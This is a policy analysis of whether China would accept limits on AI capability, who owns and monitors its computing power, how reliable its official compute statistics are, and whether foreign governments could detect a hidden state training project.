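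Official texts since 2024 show a growing fear of AI itself. But they propose monitoring, circuit breakers and human approval, all of which assume that a country can build very powerful AI and still control it. None proposes a ceiling on capability. Among the officials in MIRI's collection, Zhang Jun perhaps came closest when, as China's ambassador to the United Nations, he told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind needs "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Some Chinese scientists go further. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, but he was not speaking for the government.

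Xi might also hesitate to trust a secret project because whoever ran it would control something extremely powerful. He has removed several of his most senior generals since 2023, and a leader that suspicious might want many people watching the project, which would make it harder to hide. Or he might put someone he trusted in charge.

### Which limits would the Party want?

Limits on autonomous agents suit the Party best. According to OhmyNews, Framework 3.0 recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, that a human approve its high-risk actions, and that its credentials be cancelled when it is retired. With rules like these, officials could trace an agent's actions to a person or company, which the police would want even if agents were perfectly safe. The framework is voluntary, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal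 scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Beijing is also urging companies to put AI into every part of the economy, so it is more likely to restrict what agents may do without permission than how capable they become.

The Party would also accept limits on the power of private companies. It has imposed such limits without a treaty, and a pledge that required labs to register large training runs with the government would help officials monitor the industry. Foreign governments would benefit too, but only partly, because power that a company loses in China usually goes to the state.

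Open release is harder to predict. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Developers quickly released versions of DeepSeek's models with the refusals removed, although Colville and colleagues found that these versions often kept the official viewpoint. Framework 2.0 warns that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". These risks give the Party good reasons to keep China's best models closed.

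Yet in July, Xi urged the world to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). Open models bring China influence and customers. Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of global open-model downloads in 2025, ahead of America's 15.7%, according to Geopolitical Monitor. For now, Beijing seems to think these benefits are worth the risk, although Framework 3.0 calls for tighter management of open-source safety. A serious incident inside China involving an open model could change its mind.

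Regime security gives Beijing almost no reason to limit the state's own use of AI, because AI helps the Party stay in power by making it cheaper to censor posts and watch dissidents. The one narrow exception is military. A Party that insists on commanding the army has its own reasons to want a person, preferably a Party member, to approve any major use of force. This makes Xi's agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons easier to believe, and perhaps also the vaguer understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen. But requiring human approval wouldn't limit how powerful the army's models are.

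Pre-release testing and a cap on training compute would therefore suit the Party as long as they applied only to companies. Beijing would want labs to report incidents to its own officials but would have little reason of its own to pass the reports to Washington. If a pledge also covered state and military laboratories, foreign governments could not count on the Party's self-interest to enforce that part of it. They would have to offer something in return, and they would need some way to check compliance.

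## Who owns and can see China's AI computing power?

Foreign governments checking on state laboratories would first need to know who controls the chips, because whoever controls them can enforce a limit or break it. Private companies seem to own most of China's best accelerators, and they have reportedly trained some of their leading models abroad. The state owns the big telecoms carriers and many regional computing centres, and it is building a national network that registers computing capacity and allocates jobs across it. Officials can use the network to learn who rents chips and how heavily they are used, but much less about what they are computing.

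### What the state owns

The three state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, run most of the country's phone and internet lines, rent out data centres and sell cloud computing. China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If it built them all, they could hold roughly five million H100s.

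Much of the new capacity is going to regions with cheap electricity under "East Data, West Computing", a programme that Beijing launched in 2022 around eight hubs. The Inner Mongolia hub has about a seventh of the national total. Computing centres there pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price around Beijing or Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. Private companies also build in the hubs. Tencent keeps servers in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou. Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centres whose customers include Huawei and the retailer JD.com, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026).

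Many cities have also built their own AI computing centres, often with Huawei's chips. Some are very small, such as one that Wuhan opened in 2021 with about as much computing power as 100 H100s. Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei with cheap hydropower, has a centre that serves tourism businesses, government offices and a satellite company. A much larger site in Zhengzhou offers more than 100,000 AI cards to outside customers, according to Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026). It belongs to the national supercomputing internet, a project the science ministry began in 2023.

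The state's share of China's computing power could grow. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the leadership made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity and logistics. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing Bloomberg, reported that Beijing was preparing to invest about 2 trillion yuan in new data centres over five years.

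### How the network schedules a job

In May 2025 MIIT, the ministry that oversees telecoms, published *算力互联互通行动计划*, an action plan for linking computing centres that belong to different owners. It sent the plan directly to the three carriers as well as to provincial regulators, according to a University of Vienna database of Chinese policies. The ministry wants customers to be able to rent computing as easily as they buy water or electricity. The plan's target for 2028 is to link nearly all "public" compute, which seems to mean capacity that owners offer to outside customers.

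MIIT's design for the network has one national node, with regional and industry nodes below it. By September 2026, 17 regional nodes had official approval. A job passes through the system roughly like this:

1. A computing centre registers with its regional node, which gives it a unique code. The code identifies the owner, industry, location and type of equipment. The centre then files with the national node.
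2. The centre connects its systems to the node through a standard interface, so that the node can track its capacity.
3. A customer submits a request, and the node searches for suitable chips and network routes.
4. A cloud company, carrier or other registered reseller arranges the rental and sends the job to the chosen site.
5. The node collects data from the centre, the reseller and the application, and reports them to the national node.

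Companies build the parts of the system that match buyers with sellers, while the local telecoms regulators, which answer to MIIT, build the parts that assign the codes and monitor operations. A centre that wanted to hide a job from Beijing would therefore have to falsify the data it sent to a system it didn't run.

A city platform in Xiamen shows how detailed the records can be. Under its reporting specification, from November 2025, each centre reports daily on:

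- the identity number, maker and model of every accelerator
- the name, company code and industry of every customer
- how much computing each customer used, split between Chinese and Nvidia chips
- how busy each customer's chips, memory and network were in every hour of the day

The daily report has no field for the program a customer is running. Centres also report their contracts, using codes for types of application, so officials may learn a job's broad purpose. They could work out more from the hourly figures, because a large training run typically keeps its chips busy day and night for weeks, while a chatbot has quieter hours when its users are asleep. Officials could also multiply the number of chips by the hours worked to estimate a run's total compute, which they would need to enforce a cap. Other cities may collect less than Xiamen does.

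The network's reach is also limited. At the end of 2025, a platform described by the National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, monitored 1,129 computing facilities. It could schedule 110 EFLOPS, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second, roughly what a thousand H100s can do at the precision common in training. China reported 1,590 EFLOPS of AI compute at the time, so the platform could schedule at most about 7% of it.

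MIIT has a separate platform. In April 2026 one of its officials still described "full-coverage automated monitoring" as a next step, according to People's Daily Online's *China to advance forward-looking research in space computing power technologies* (2026). In September the ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide, but the announcement doesn't show that every site reports as much as Xiamen's centres do. Counting the supercomputing internet, China has at least three national systems under different bodies, and its ministries don't always share what they know.

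In January 2025 Shanghai's economic commission told data-centre companies to list every site above 100 standard racks on a national system, in line with an MIIT survey (上海市经济信息化委 (2025)). A standard rack draws 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts, enough for about 200 H100s. Alibaba would have to register a cluster of that size even if it rented none of it out. Officials would then know where the chips were, but not what Alibaba was doing with them.

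### What private companies own

Chinese technology companies rarely publish how many accelerators they have, so any breakdown by owner has to combine figures that measure different things. The best figures for the state carriers, from their half-year results for June 2025, add up to about 168 EFLOPS, roughly a fifth of the national total at the time. For ByteDance and Tencent, the Financial Times reported estimates of Nvidia orders in 2024 by the consultancy Omdia.

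| Owner or site | Best available figure | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three state carriers | About 168 EFLOPS | June 2025 | Includes partners' machines on the carriers' platforms |
| Zhengzhou site | More than 100,000 cards | July 2026 | Cards differ greatly in power |
| ByteDance and Tencent | About 230,000 Nvidia chips each | 2024 | Estimated orders, including the weaker H20 |
| ByteDance in Malaysia | About 36,000 Nvidia B200s | Reported in 2026 | Rented, and based on press reports |
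| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI over three years | Planned in February 2025 | A budget, not a number of chips |
| Baidu | One cluster of 30,000 of its own Kunlun chips | April 2025 | Company's claim about a single site |
| DeepSeek | 2,048 Nvidia H800s for training its V3 model | December 2024 | One training run, not everything it owns |

Spending estimates are no more precise. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, cites one estimate of less than $40 billion for the major Chinese cloud companies in 2025 and another of $98 billion for China as a whole. The lower estimate doesn't appear to include ByteDance, one of the biggest spenders.

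Even so, private companies probably own most of the advanced Nvidia chips, judging by this year's H200 deliveries and the large orders for weaker Nvidia models. The state has a much stronger position in Chinese-made chips and data center buildings. A private company may own its servers but depend on a state telecom carrier for the data center that houses them.

Renting computing power abroad made up for some of what the companies couldn't buy. Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asia, and ByteDance got its B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. Both claims come from press coverage collected in a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP that argues for tighter export controls. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Alibaba and Moonshot rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other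 Chinese developers.

### Empty racks and mixed chips

Many of the state-backed centres struggled to find customers. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese data centres were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity, and a few months earlier MIT Technology Review had cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. Local governments had rushed to build after ChatGPT appeared, often far from any AI company.

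These figures are more than a year old, and demand has risen sharply since. By the end of March 2026, Chinese AI services were processing more than 140 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one), over a thousand times as many as at the start of 2024. Yet officials at MIIT's September conference were still talking about making better use of existing capacity. New figures could also mislead. On Xiamen's platform, for example, a whole centre's "usage rate" is the share of its capacity that customers have rented, so a chip that a customer rents but leaves idle counts as used.

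Beijing also decides which chips these centres may buy. Shanghai set a target for Chinese chips to supply more than half of the capacity in its AI computing centres by 2025. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

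Labs find it harder to train models at Chinese-only centres. Most Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, and China's own chips come from about a dozen makers with incompatible software, according to the House committee. A centre with 3,000 Huawei chips and 3,000 from another company can't simply run one job on all 6,000. MIIT's action plan calls for software to solve this problem on clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 mixed chips. A separate MIIT list of technical challenges set a 2026 goal of training a trillion-parameter model on 10,000 cards for 30 days without serious interruption. These targets suggest that such runs weren't yet routine on mixed hardware.

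Linking centres through the national network doesn't solve the problem either, because the scheduler can assign a job to a site but can't give distant sites the very fast links that a large training run needs. At a third of its rated speed, Wuhan's original centre would need more than nine years to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations.

Zhengzhou is a more serious candidate. If its cards average only a tenth of an H100's power, together they would equal 10,000 H100s and could reach 10²⁵ operations in about five weeks, provided they could work as a single cluster. According to Luong, Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train Qwen3-Max, one of China's largest models of 2025. Zhengzhou could in theory match that in under two months. The American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which would take Zhengzhou almost five years.

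### The network as a control point

A government that owns the network has good tools to hold private companies to a pledge. It could require a licence for any job above a certain size and have the regional nodes flag customers who exceed that size. If a lab carried on, officials could tell the carrier or the city centre to end the rental the same day. They could also give other governments a national total from the usage reports. Shanghai's guideline on scheduling already calls for stronger government steering of the city's computing.

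This works best on companies that rent computing power. A lab training on its own servers doesn't need the scheduler or even a fast internet connection, so cutting it off from the network would do little. Officials would have to cut its electricity, send inspectors or threaten the founder. Using electricity is probably the best of these options because state companies run the grid, and Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half, a subsidy they could withdraw. But labs might get electricity elsewhere, as bitcoin miners did from small dams outside the main grid.

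### The network as a hiding place

If the government wanted to break a pause secretly, it could choose a state-owned centre with thousands of Huawei chips and have a research institute rent them through an ordinary-looking company. On a form like Xiamen's, the job would appear as a company name, a code and an industry. Only the people running the project would need to know what it was, and they could hide it from the centre's other customers and the local regulator. The leadership could also tell the centre not to report the job.

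Shareholders would be unlikely to notice a large state job. The three carriers are publicly listed and publish their total capacity and spending, but not what each customer computes, and they can withhold state secrets. Idle capacity would also make the job easier to hide, because it could run on chips nobody else wanted instead of pushing out paying customers, who might complain or talk.

Military sites are an even simpler option, because a network that sells "public" compute doesn't need to include them. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from a German think tank that studies China, describes the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen as building AI infrastructure for military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of sharing technology between the army and the civilian economy. Such work could fall entirely outside the scheduling system, leaving Beijing with the least information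 about the part of its AI industry that a foreign government would most want to inspect.

State centres have chips, but a hidden project would also need engineers. Most engineers who know how to train a leading model work for private labs, and moving dozens of them to Inner Mongolia could attract attention.

### Where the labs have trained

Neither case fits the record well so far. China's scheduling network would not have shown the reported overseas runs, because the chips were outside China. Only a register of sites would have shown DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, since a company training on its own chips has no reason to use the scheduler. If Beijing had tried to enforce a compute cap through the network alone, it could have missed some of the most important runs of the past two years.

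State sites have a modest record of training large models. In 2021 Peng Cheng Laboratory's Huawei cluster trained PanGu-α, a model with 200 billion parameters, and the laboratory also worked with Baidu on a version of Ernie with 260 billion. In 2024 China Telecom announced a model with a trillion parameters that it had trained on Chinese chips. State facilities can therefore run large training jobs, including jobs with private companies. The developers publicised the results in all three cases, but a record of publicised runs can't rule out secret ones.

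### What Washington's new rule changes

Until November 2026 the United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but generally let them rent the same chips in other countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of that gap. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined computing power. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, 750 H100s would take about 15 months to reach 10²⁵. ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia is roughly a hundred times the limit.

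The rule covers some obvious workarounds. It treats data centres that share a workload as one, and it includes computing that a Chinese company gets through a middleman, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also covers chips already installed if the data centre starts using them for large Chinese customers. A licence is also needed when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Separately, chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, with exceptions for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

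The rule doesn't force every Chinese lab to move its computing back to China. Operators already serving large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and American officials will decide case by case. Recommendation systems like the one that chooses videos for TikTok are exempt, so ByteDance has a legitimate reason to keep renting chips abroad. An operator might struggle to tell whether the company was also training a chatbot on the same chips.

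Early signs point to delays. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but could slip into 2027, partly because of the rule, VOA reported, citing Reuters. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas computing.

Labs that lose foreign capacity will probably turn to Nvidia chips inside China, Huawei's chips, or both. Beijing could let in more of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Huawei's chips are in limited supply, and US officials estimated that the company could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to adapt their systems, and Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

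Beijing could police its AI companies more easily if they did more of their training at home. A lab that wanted to escape a Chinese compute cap could previously have rented chips in Malaysia, where Chinese regulators have no authority. It would now need an American licence for a large run there, which would in effect help Beijing enforce its cap. At home, the lab would rely on chips that Beijing had let through customs and on electricity from state companies, and its site should be on the national register.

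Foreign governments, however, would see less of Chinese labs' training. An overseas data centre has a foreign operator and a host government that can ask questions. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If the same training run moved to Inner Mongolia, Chinese officials would get that information instead. More legitimate training inside China would also make a secret state project harder to detect.

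Over time, the rule could also make state centres more useful for a secret project. These centres have plenty of Chinese chips, but the software for training large models on them is immature, which is one of the main obstacles to a forbidden run there. If DeepSeek and Zhipu solve this software problem because they can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad, the state could use their methods in its own centres.

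## Can China's official computing figures be trusted?

A cap on training compute would probably begin with each government declaring how much computing power its country has. China already publishes such a figure every few months. The latest is 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" at the end of September 2026, or roughly 2.6 million H100s. Outside estimates fall in the same range, so the figure is probably not wildly wrong. But a cap would need much more precision. An error of 1% would be about 26,000 H100s, which could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in about two weeks at the speed assumed earlier. A cap would also give Chinese officials, who now benefit from reporting a high number, a reason to report a low one.

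### What economists found in the growth figures

The Chinese statistic that outsiders have scrutinized most is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Even Li Keqiang, who later became premier, allegedly admitted that the official estimates were unreliable, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*

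China's GDP figures are built from reports by local officials, who gain from reporting high growth. The National Bureau of Statistics knows that they exaggerate, so it adjusts their numbers when it calculates the national total. Chen, Chen and colleagues found in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019) that these adjustments had averaged about 5% of GDP since the mid-2000s. They traced the whole gap between the local and national figures to industrial output on the production side and to investment on the spending side.

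They then estimated growth again from local data that officials have less opportunity to fake, including value-added tax receipts, where an invented payment would leave the treasury short of money. On this evidence, the bureau's corrections were too small after 2008. Chen and colleagues put growth between 2008 and 2016 at 1.7 percentage points a year below the official rate, which would make the 2016 economy about 12% smaller than reported. Some of that gap could come from tax policy, because receipts also change when the government changes rates or collects more strictly.

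Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015), in *Is China Fudging its Figures?*, tested which Chinese statistics rose and fell with the exports to China that its trading partners reported from 2000 to 2014. Chinese officials never handle those export records. GDP became a much better guide after 2008, but an index built from electricity, rail freight, raw materials and retail sales still did better than GDP alone. Their 2019 update, *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?*, used eight indicators and again found that Chinese statistics had broadly become more reliable.

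That result is compatible with the tax study. Trade data can show whether GDP rises and falls at the right times, but they would not reveal a government adding two percentage points to its growth rate every year.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares reported growth with the brightness of countries at night, which satellites measure and governments can hardly fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies report more growth than democracies do. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so one that reported 6% would really have grown by about 4.4%. This is an average over many countries, so it doesn't show how far off China's own figures are. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) used night lights to weight various Chinese indicators and found that China's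 official growth figures may instead be too low.

Recent work is just as divided. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated that China's economy grew by 2.4% to 2.8% in 2024, about half the official 5%. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board wrote in a 2025 note that they didn't think the official rate was overstated.

For a restraint pledge, it matters most which figures are wrong. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy, where he works, that autocracies avoid inflating figures that others can check, such as international trade. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption. An imported accelerator should appear in another country's trade records, but a computing centre that a city government builds is public investment, and no other country keeps its own records of it.

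Beijing can also stop publishing a figure. In August 2023 it suspended the youth unemployment rate, which had reached a record 21.3% in June. It resumed publication in January 2024 with a rate of 14.9% that excluded students. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that officials had stopped publishing hundreds of data series, including some on land sales and foreign investment.

### What does an EFLOPS measure?

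The definition of official computing power has changed too, and this matters more than any exaggeration outsiders have found. An EFLOPS measures calculations per second, but some calculations take much more work than others. Chips can process numbers stored in fewer bits faster, but less accurately. AI developers moved from 32-bit numbers (FP32) to 16-bit (FP16), and 8-bit numbers (FP8) double the speed again, as an engineer at the chipmaker Moore Threads explained in the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025).

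In July 2026, Huawei showed a machine in Shanghai that links 1,024 accelerators. It does 1 EFLOPS at FP8 and 2 EFLOPS at FP4, according to 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. It would probably do about 0.5 EFLOPS at FP16. A company could truthfully declare the machine as 0.5, 1 or 2 EFLOPS unless the agreement specified the precision.

Published totals for China's AI computing differ for the same reason:

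| Who counted | Date | "Intelligent" compute (EFLOPS) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT, older series | End of 2024 | 90 | Not stated, probably FP32 |
| IDC and Inspur | 2024 | 725 | Not stated, probably FP16 |
| National Data Administration | End of 2025 | 1,590 | FP16 |
| MIIT | March 2026 | 1,882 | Not stated |
| MIIT | June 2026 | 2,185 | FP16 |
| NDRC | July 2026 | 2,450 | Not stated |
| MIIT | September 2026 | 2,592 | Not stated, presumably FP16 |

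The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives the ministry's older figures for the end of 2024, which were 280 EFLOPS of total computing, including 90 of intelligent computing. The market research company IDC and the server maker Inspur put intelligent computing for the same year at 725 EFLOPS, as 谷 reported. By June 2025 the ministry's own figure was about 789 EFLOPS, calculated from the 177% growth over the next year that ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* cites.

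The most likely explanation for the ninefold jump in six months is that the ministry switched from FP32 to FP16, perhaps while also counting more machines. Nobody installed nine times as many AI chips in that time. The Beijing government used FP32 in its 2022 definitions for data centres. An H100 does about 1 PFLOPS (a thousandth of an EFLOPS) at FP16 but about 0.07 PFLOPS at ordinary FP32, so a change of precision could account for most of the jump.

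The switch also makes the old targets meaningless. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set a goal of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35%, or about 105 EFLOPS. In the new units, China's intelligent computing capacity was fifteen times that target.

### What does the ministry count?

"Intelligent computing" means computing on chips suited to AI, such as graphics processors and Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The rest is supercomputing and general computing on ordinary processors. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, put the total for all kinds above 3,100 EFLOPS in November, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. If he used the same precision, the intelligent share would be about 84%, compared with 32% in the older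 series.

Xie Cun, who heads the ministry's communications bureau, announced the September total at a government press conference, according to 周 and 赵 (2026) in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. The ministry repeated the total on 24 November, so it was still the latest figure then, according to Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026). Neither announcement defines the figure or lists the sites behind it.

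Estimates of China's computing power depend heavily on the counting method. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which works under MIIT, published two totals for 2023 in its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025). It found 230 EFLOPS by counting data centres in use and 435 EFLOPS by counting servers sold over the previous six years. Two-thirds of the larger total was intelligent computing. Some of the servers sold were presumably in company offices or had already been scrapped.

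Only part of the current total is connected to a system that officials could inspect directly. The national platform for linking computing centres had connected 362 EFLOPS by the end of September, about a seventh of the 2,592 total, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026). The figure for the rest presumably depends on reports from operators and local regulators, although MIIT says it now monitors the whole country.

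The ministries' figures don't quite match either. The NDRC's figure for July is 265 EFLOPS above MIIT's for June, but MIIT's total rose by only another 142 EFLOPS in August and September. Installation may have been uneven, or the two agencies may differ in what they count.

### How many chips is that?

The figure of 2.6 million H100s is a measure of combined speed, counting each H100 as 0.99 PFLOPS at FP16. The number of chips must be much higher because most of them are weaker than an H100. For comparison, Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* by Epoch AI, an American research institute that tracks computing power.

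*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up China's domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The official total falls well inside that range. But the estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which a count of Chinese data centres should leave out. Without them, the estimate would be lower, perhaps below the official total.

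Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points slightly the other way. It gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million, while the official figure for the end of that year converts to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips might explain some of the difference, since companies have good reason to keep them off any list that could leak to Washington. But Epoch AI's range for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the gap is well within the uncertainty.

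The conversion adds some error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates H100-equivalents from chips' speed at 8 bits, while the Chinese total uses their speed at 16 bits. The two methods agree only for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

The growth in 2026 is harder to explain than the level. The official total rose by about 1,000 EFLOPS in the first nine months of the year, equivalent to a million H100s. Yet Beijing was keeping most H200s out, and American officials had estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. China's capacity grew about 2.5 times over the year to September, about the same as the annual growth Epoch AI calculated for the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide since 2024. If the official figures are right, China kept pace with the rest of the world while Beijing and Washington were both restricting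 its access to the best chips.

Chinese factories may have produced far more than Washington expected, and data centres may have switched on chips they had bought earlier. The ministry was also extending its monitoring to more sites across the country, which would raise the reported total even if nobody installed new chips. The published figures don't separate new chips from newly counted ones.

Figures on use are even less comparable. MIIT put the utilisation of computing facilities nationwide at 71.4% in June, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis, which estimates how many chips China would need for its AI work, assumes that only 10% to 30% of the fleet is running at any moment. The ministry may define utilisation differently, as Xiamen's platform does. Beijing's 2022 definitions treat it as the share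 of a data centre's racks in use. CAICT's researchers wrote in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) that use varied widely between AI computing centres, and singled out those led by local governments and state platforms as needing improvement.

If 10% of the fleet were running instead of the assumed 20%, ChinaTalk's estimate of how many chips China has would double.

### Who gains from a wrong number?

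Almost everyone who reports computing power in China has an incentive to give high figures. MIIT wants 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). That is nearly four times the September total. The 2023 action plan promised a regular index of computing power, and provinces now boast about their rankings in it. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) says Jiangsu ranked second, with 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, but doesn't state the numerical precision used.

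Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, claims more than 125 EFLOPS of computing power, 96% of it for AI, and wants to become the "world's computing valley". 廉 (2026) reported in the statistics bureau's newspaper that the city sets aside 128 million yuan a year to support the industry. There is no evidence that Hohhot's figure is false. But in January 2018 Inner Mongolia's government admitted that 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist, and its officials have a similar incentive to overstate computing power.

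A cap would reverse the incentive to overstate computing power. If Beijing had promised to stay below a certain total and wanted to cheat, it would leave chips out of its declaration. Foreign governments could not correct for this by assuming that Chinese figures run 5% or 35% too high, because the figures would then be too low.

The same officials have misreported figures in both directions before. While they were exaggerating growth, China's birth limits gave them a reason to undercount children. In 2016 Yaojiang Shi and John Kennedy compared the number of children recorded as born in 1990 with the number of 20-year-olds in the 2010 census, and found about four million more young adults than recorded births. Martinez found a similar pattern across countries in an earlier version of his paper, where autocracies exaggerated their GDP more once they no longer qualified for foreign aid. While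 a country still qualifies, reporting a high GDP may cost it aid money.

Whether Beijing would gain by overstating or understating its computing would also depend on the wording of the agreement. Suppose both countries promised to cut their computing by 20% from a declared starting level. Beijing would gain by overstating that level, since it could then meet part of the cut by claiming to remove chips that never existed. After the starting date, it would gain by understating how much computing it still had.

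If China divided a national cap among its provinces, a mayor with a quota would have the same reason to hide chips from Beijing that village officials under birth quotas had to hide births. Beijing might unknowingly send Washington a figure that was too low. American analysts who discovered the missing chips might mistake a local cover-up for a state-directed breach.

Beijing's past figures would make crude cheating harder, because a government that has announced 2,592 EFLOPS can't easily declare 1,500 the next year. But it could change the units again. Going back to FP32 would cut the total by up to nine-tenths, even if every figure were accurate. An agreement would therefore have to specify the precision, the types of chip and the date. Declaring chips by model and quantity would be better still, since both sides could then do the conversion themselves.

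### What can outsiders check?

| Declared figure | Outside evidence | How useful the check is |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported chips | Sellers' accounts and other countries' export records | Good |
| Smuggled chips | Mismatched trade records and court cases | Gives only a wide range |
| State carriers' capacity | Company reports and published spending | Fair, but includes partners' machines |
| Chinese-made chips | Makers' sales and estimates of factory output | Rough |
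| National total | Sum of the above | Can expose a large error, but not a missing cluster |
| Utilisation and purpose | Almost none | Poor |
| Military computing | No published total | None |

Imports are the best-documented part because two countries record each shipment. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a tool that estimates countries' shares of AI chips from customs records. Epoch AI had already found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. It considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling.

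In this case the Chinese figure is probably more accurate. The smugglers had to hide the chips from Malaysian and American officials but had less need to hide them on arrival. Fernald and his colleagues assumed that the trading partner's records would be the accurate ones, which is usually sensible, but here the exporter had the stronger motive to lie. Under a cap, Chinese customs would also have a motive to misreport.

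Counting buildings and racks is a poor way to check the official total, because the declared racks could hold several times the declared AI chips. China had more than 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, according to a Xinhua summary on Global Times' Chinese site. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they could supply about 34 gigawatts. Chips providing the official 1,590 EFLOPS would need a little over 2 gigawatts if they were as efficient as H100s, and perhaps twice that with Chinese hardware.

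A treaty also could not rely on the total alone to catch a secret training run. China's own statisticians adjust GDP by about 5% on average, and 5% of the computing total is about 130,000 H100s. A cluster of that size could match the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 in about four and a half months. Outside estimates are too imprecise to detect a gap that small, since ChinaTalk's highest figure is more than twice its lowest.

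The checks will also get weaker as China replaces foreign chips with its own. A Huawei accelerator sent from a Chinese factory to a data centre in Inner Mongolia crosses no border, so only Chinese officials and the companies involved record the shipment.

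## Could outsiders detect a hidden state AI project?

National totals are too imprecise to reveal one missing cluster, so foreign governments would have to find the project itself. Without China's cooperation, they would have a good chance of noticing a new, purpose-built site with 100,000 accelerators, though perhaps not before it had finished its first training run. They could easily miss 10,000 accelerators inside an old factory, and they would have almost no way to detect forbidden work in a data centre that China had already declared.

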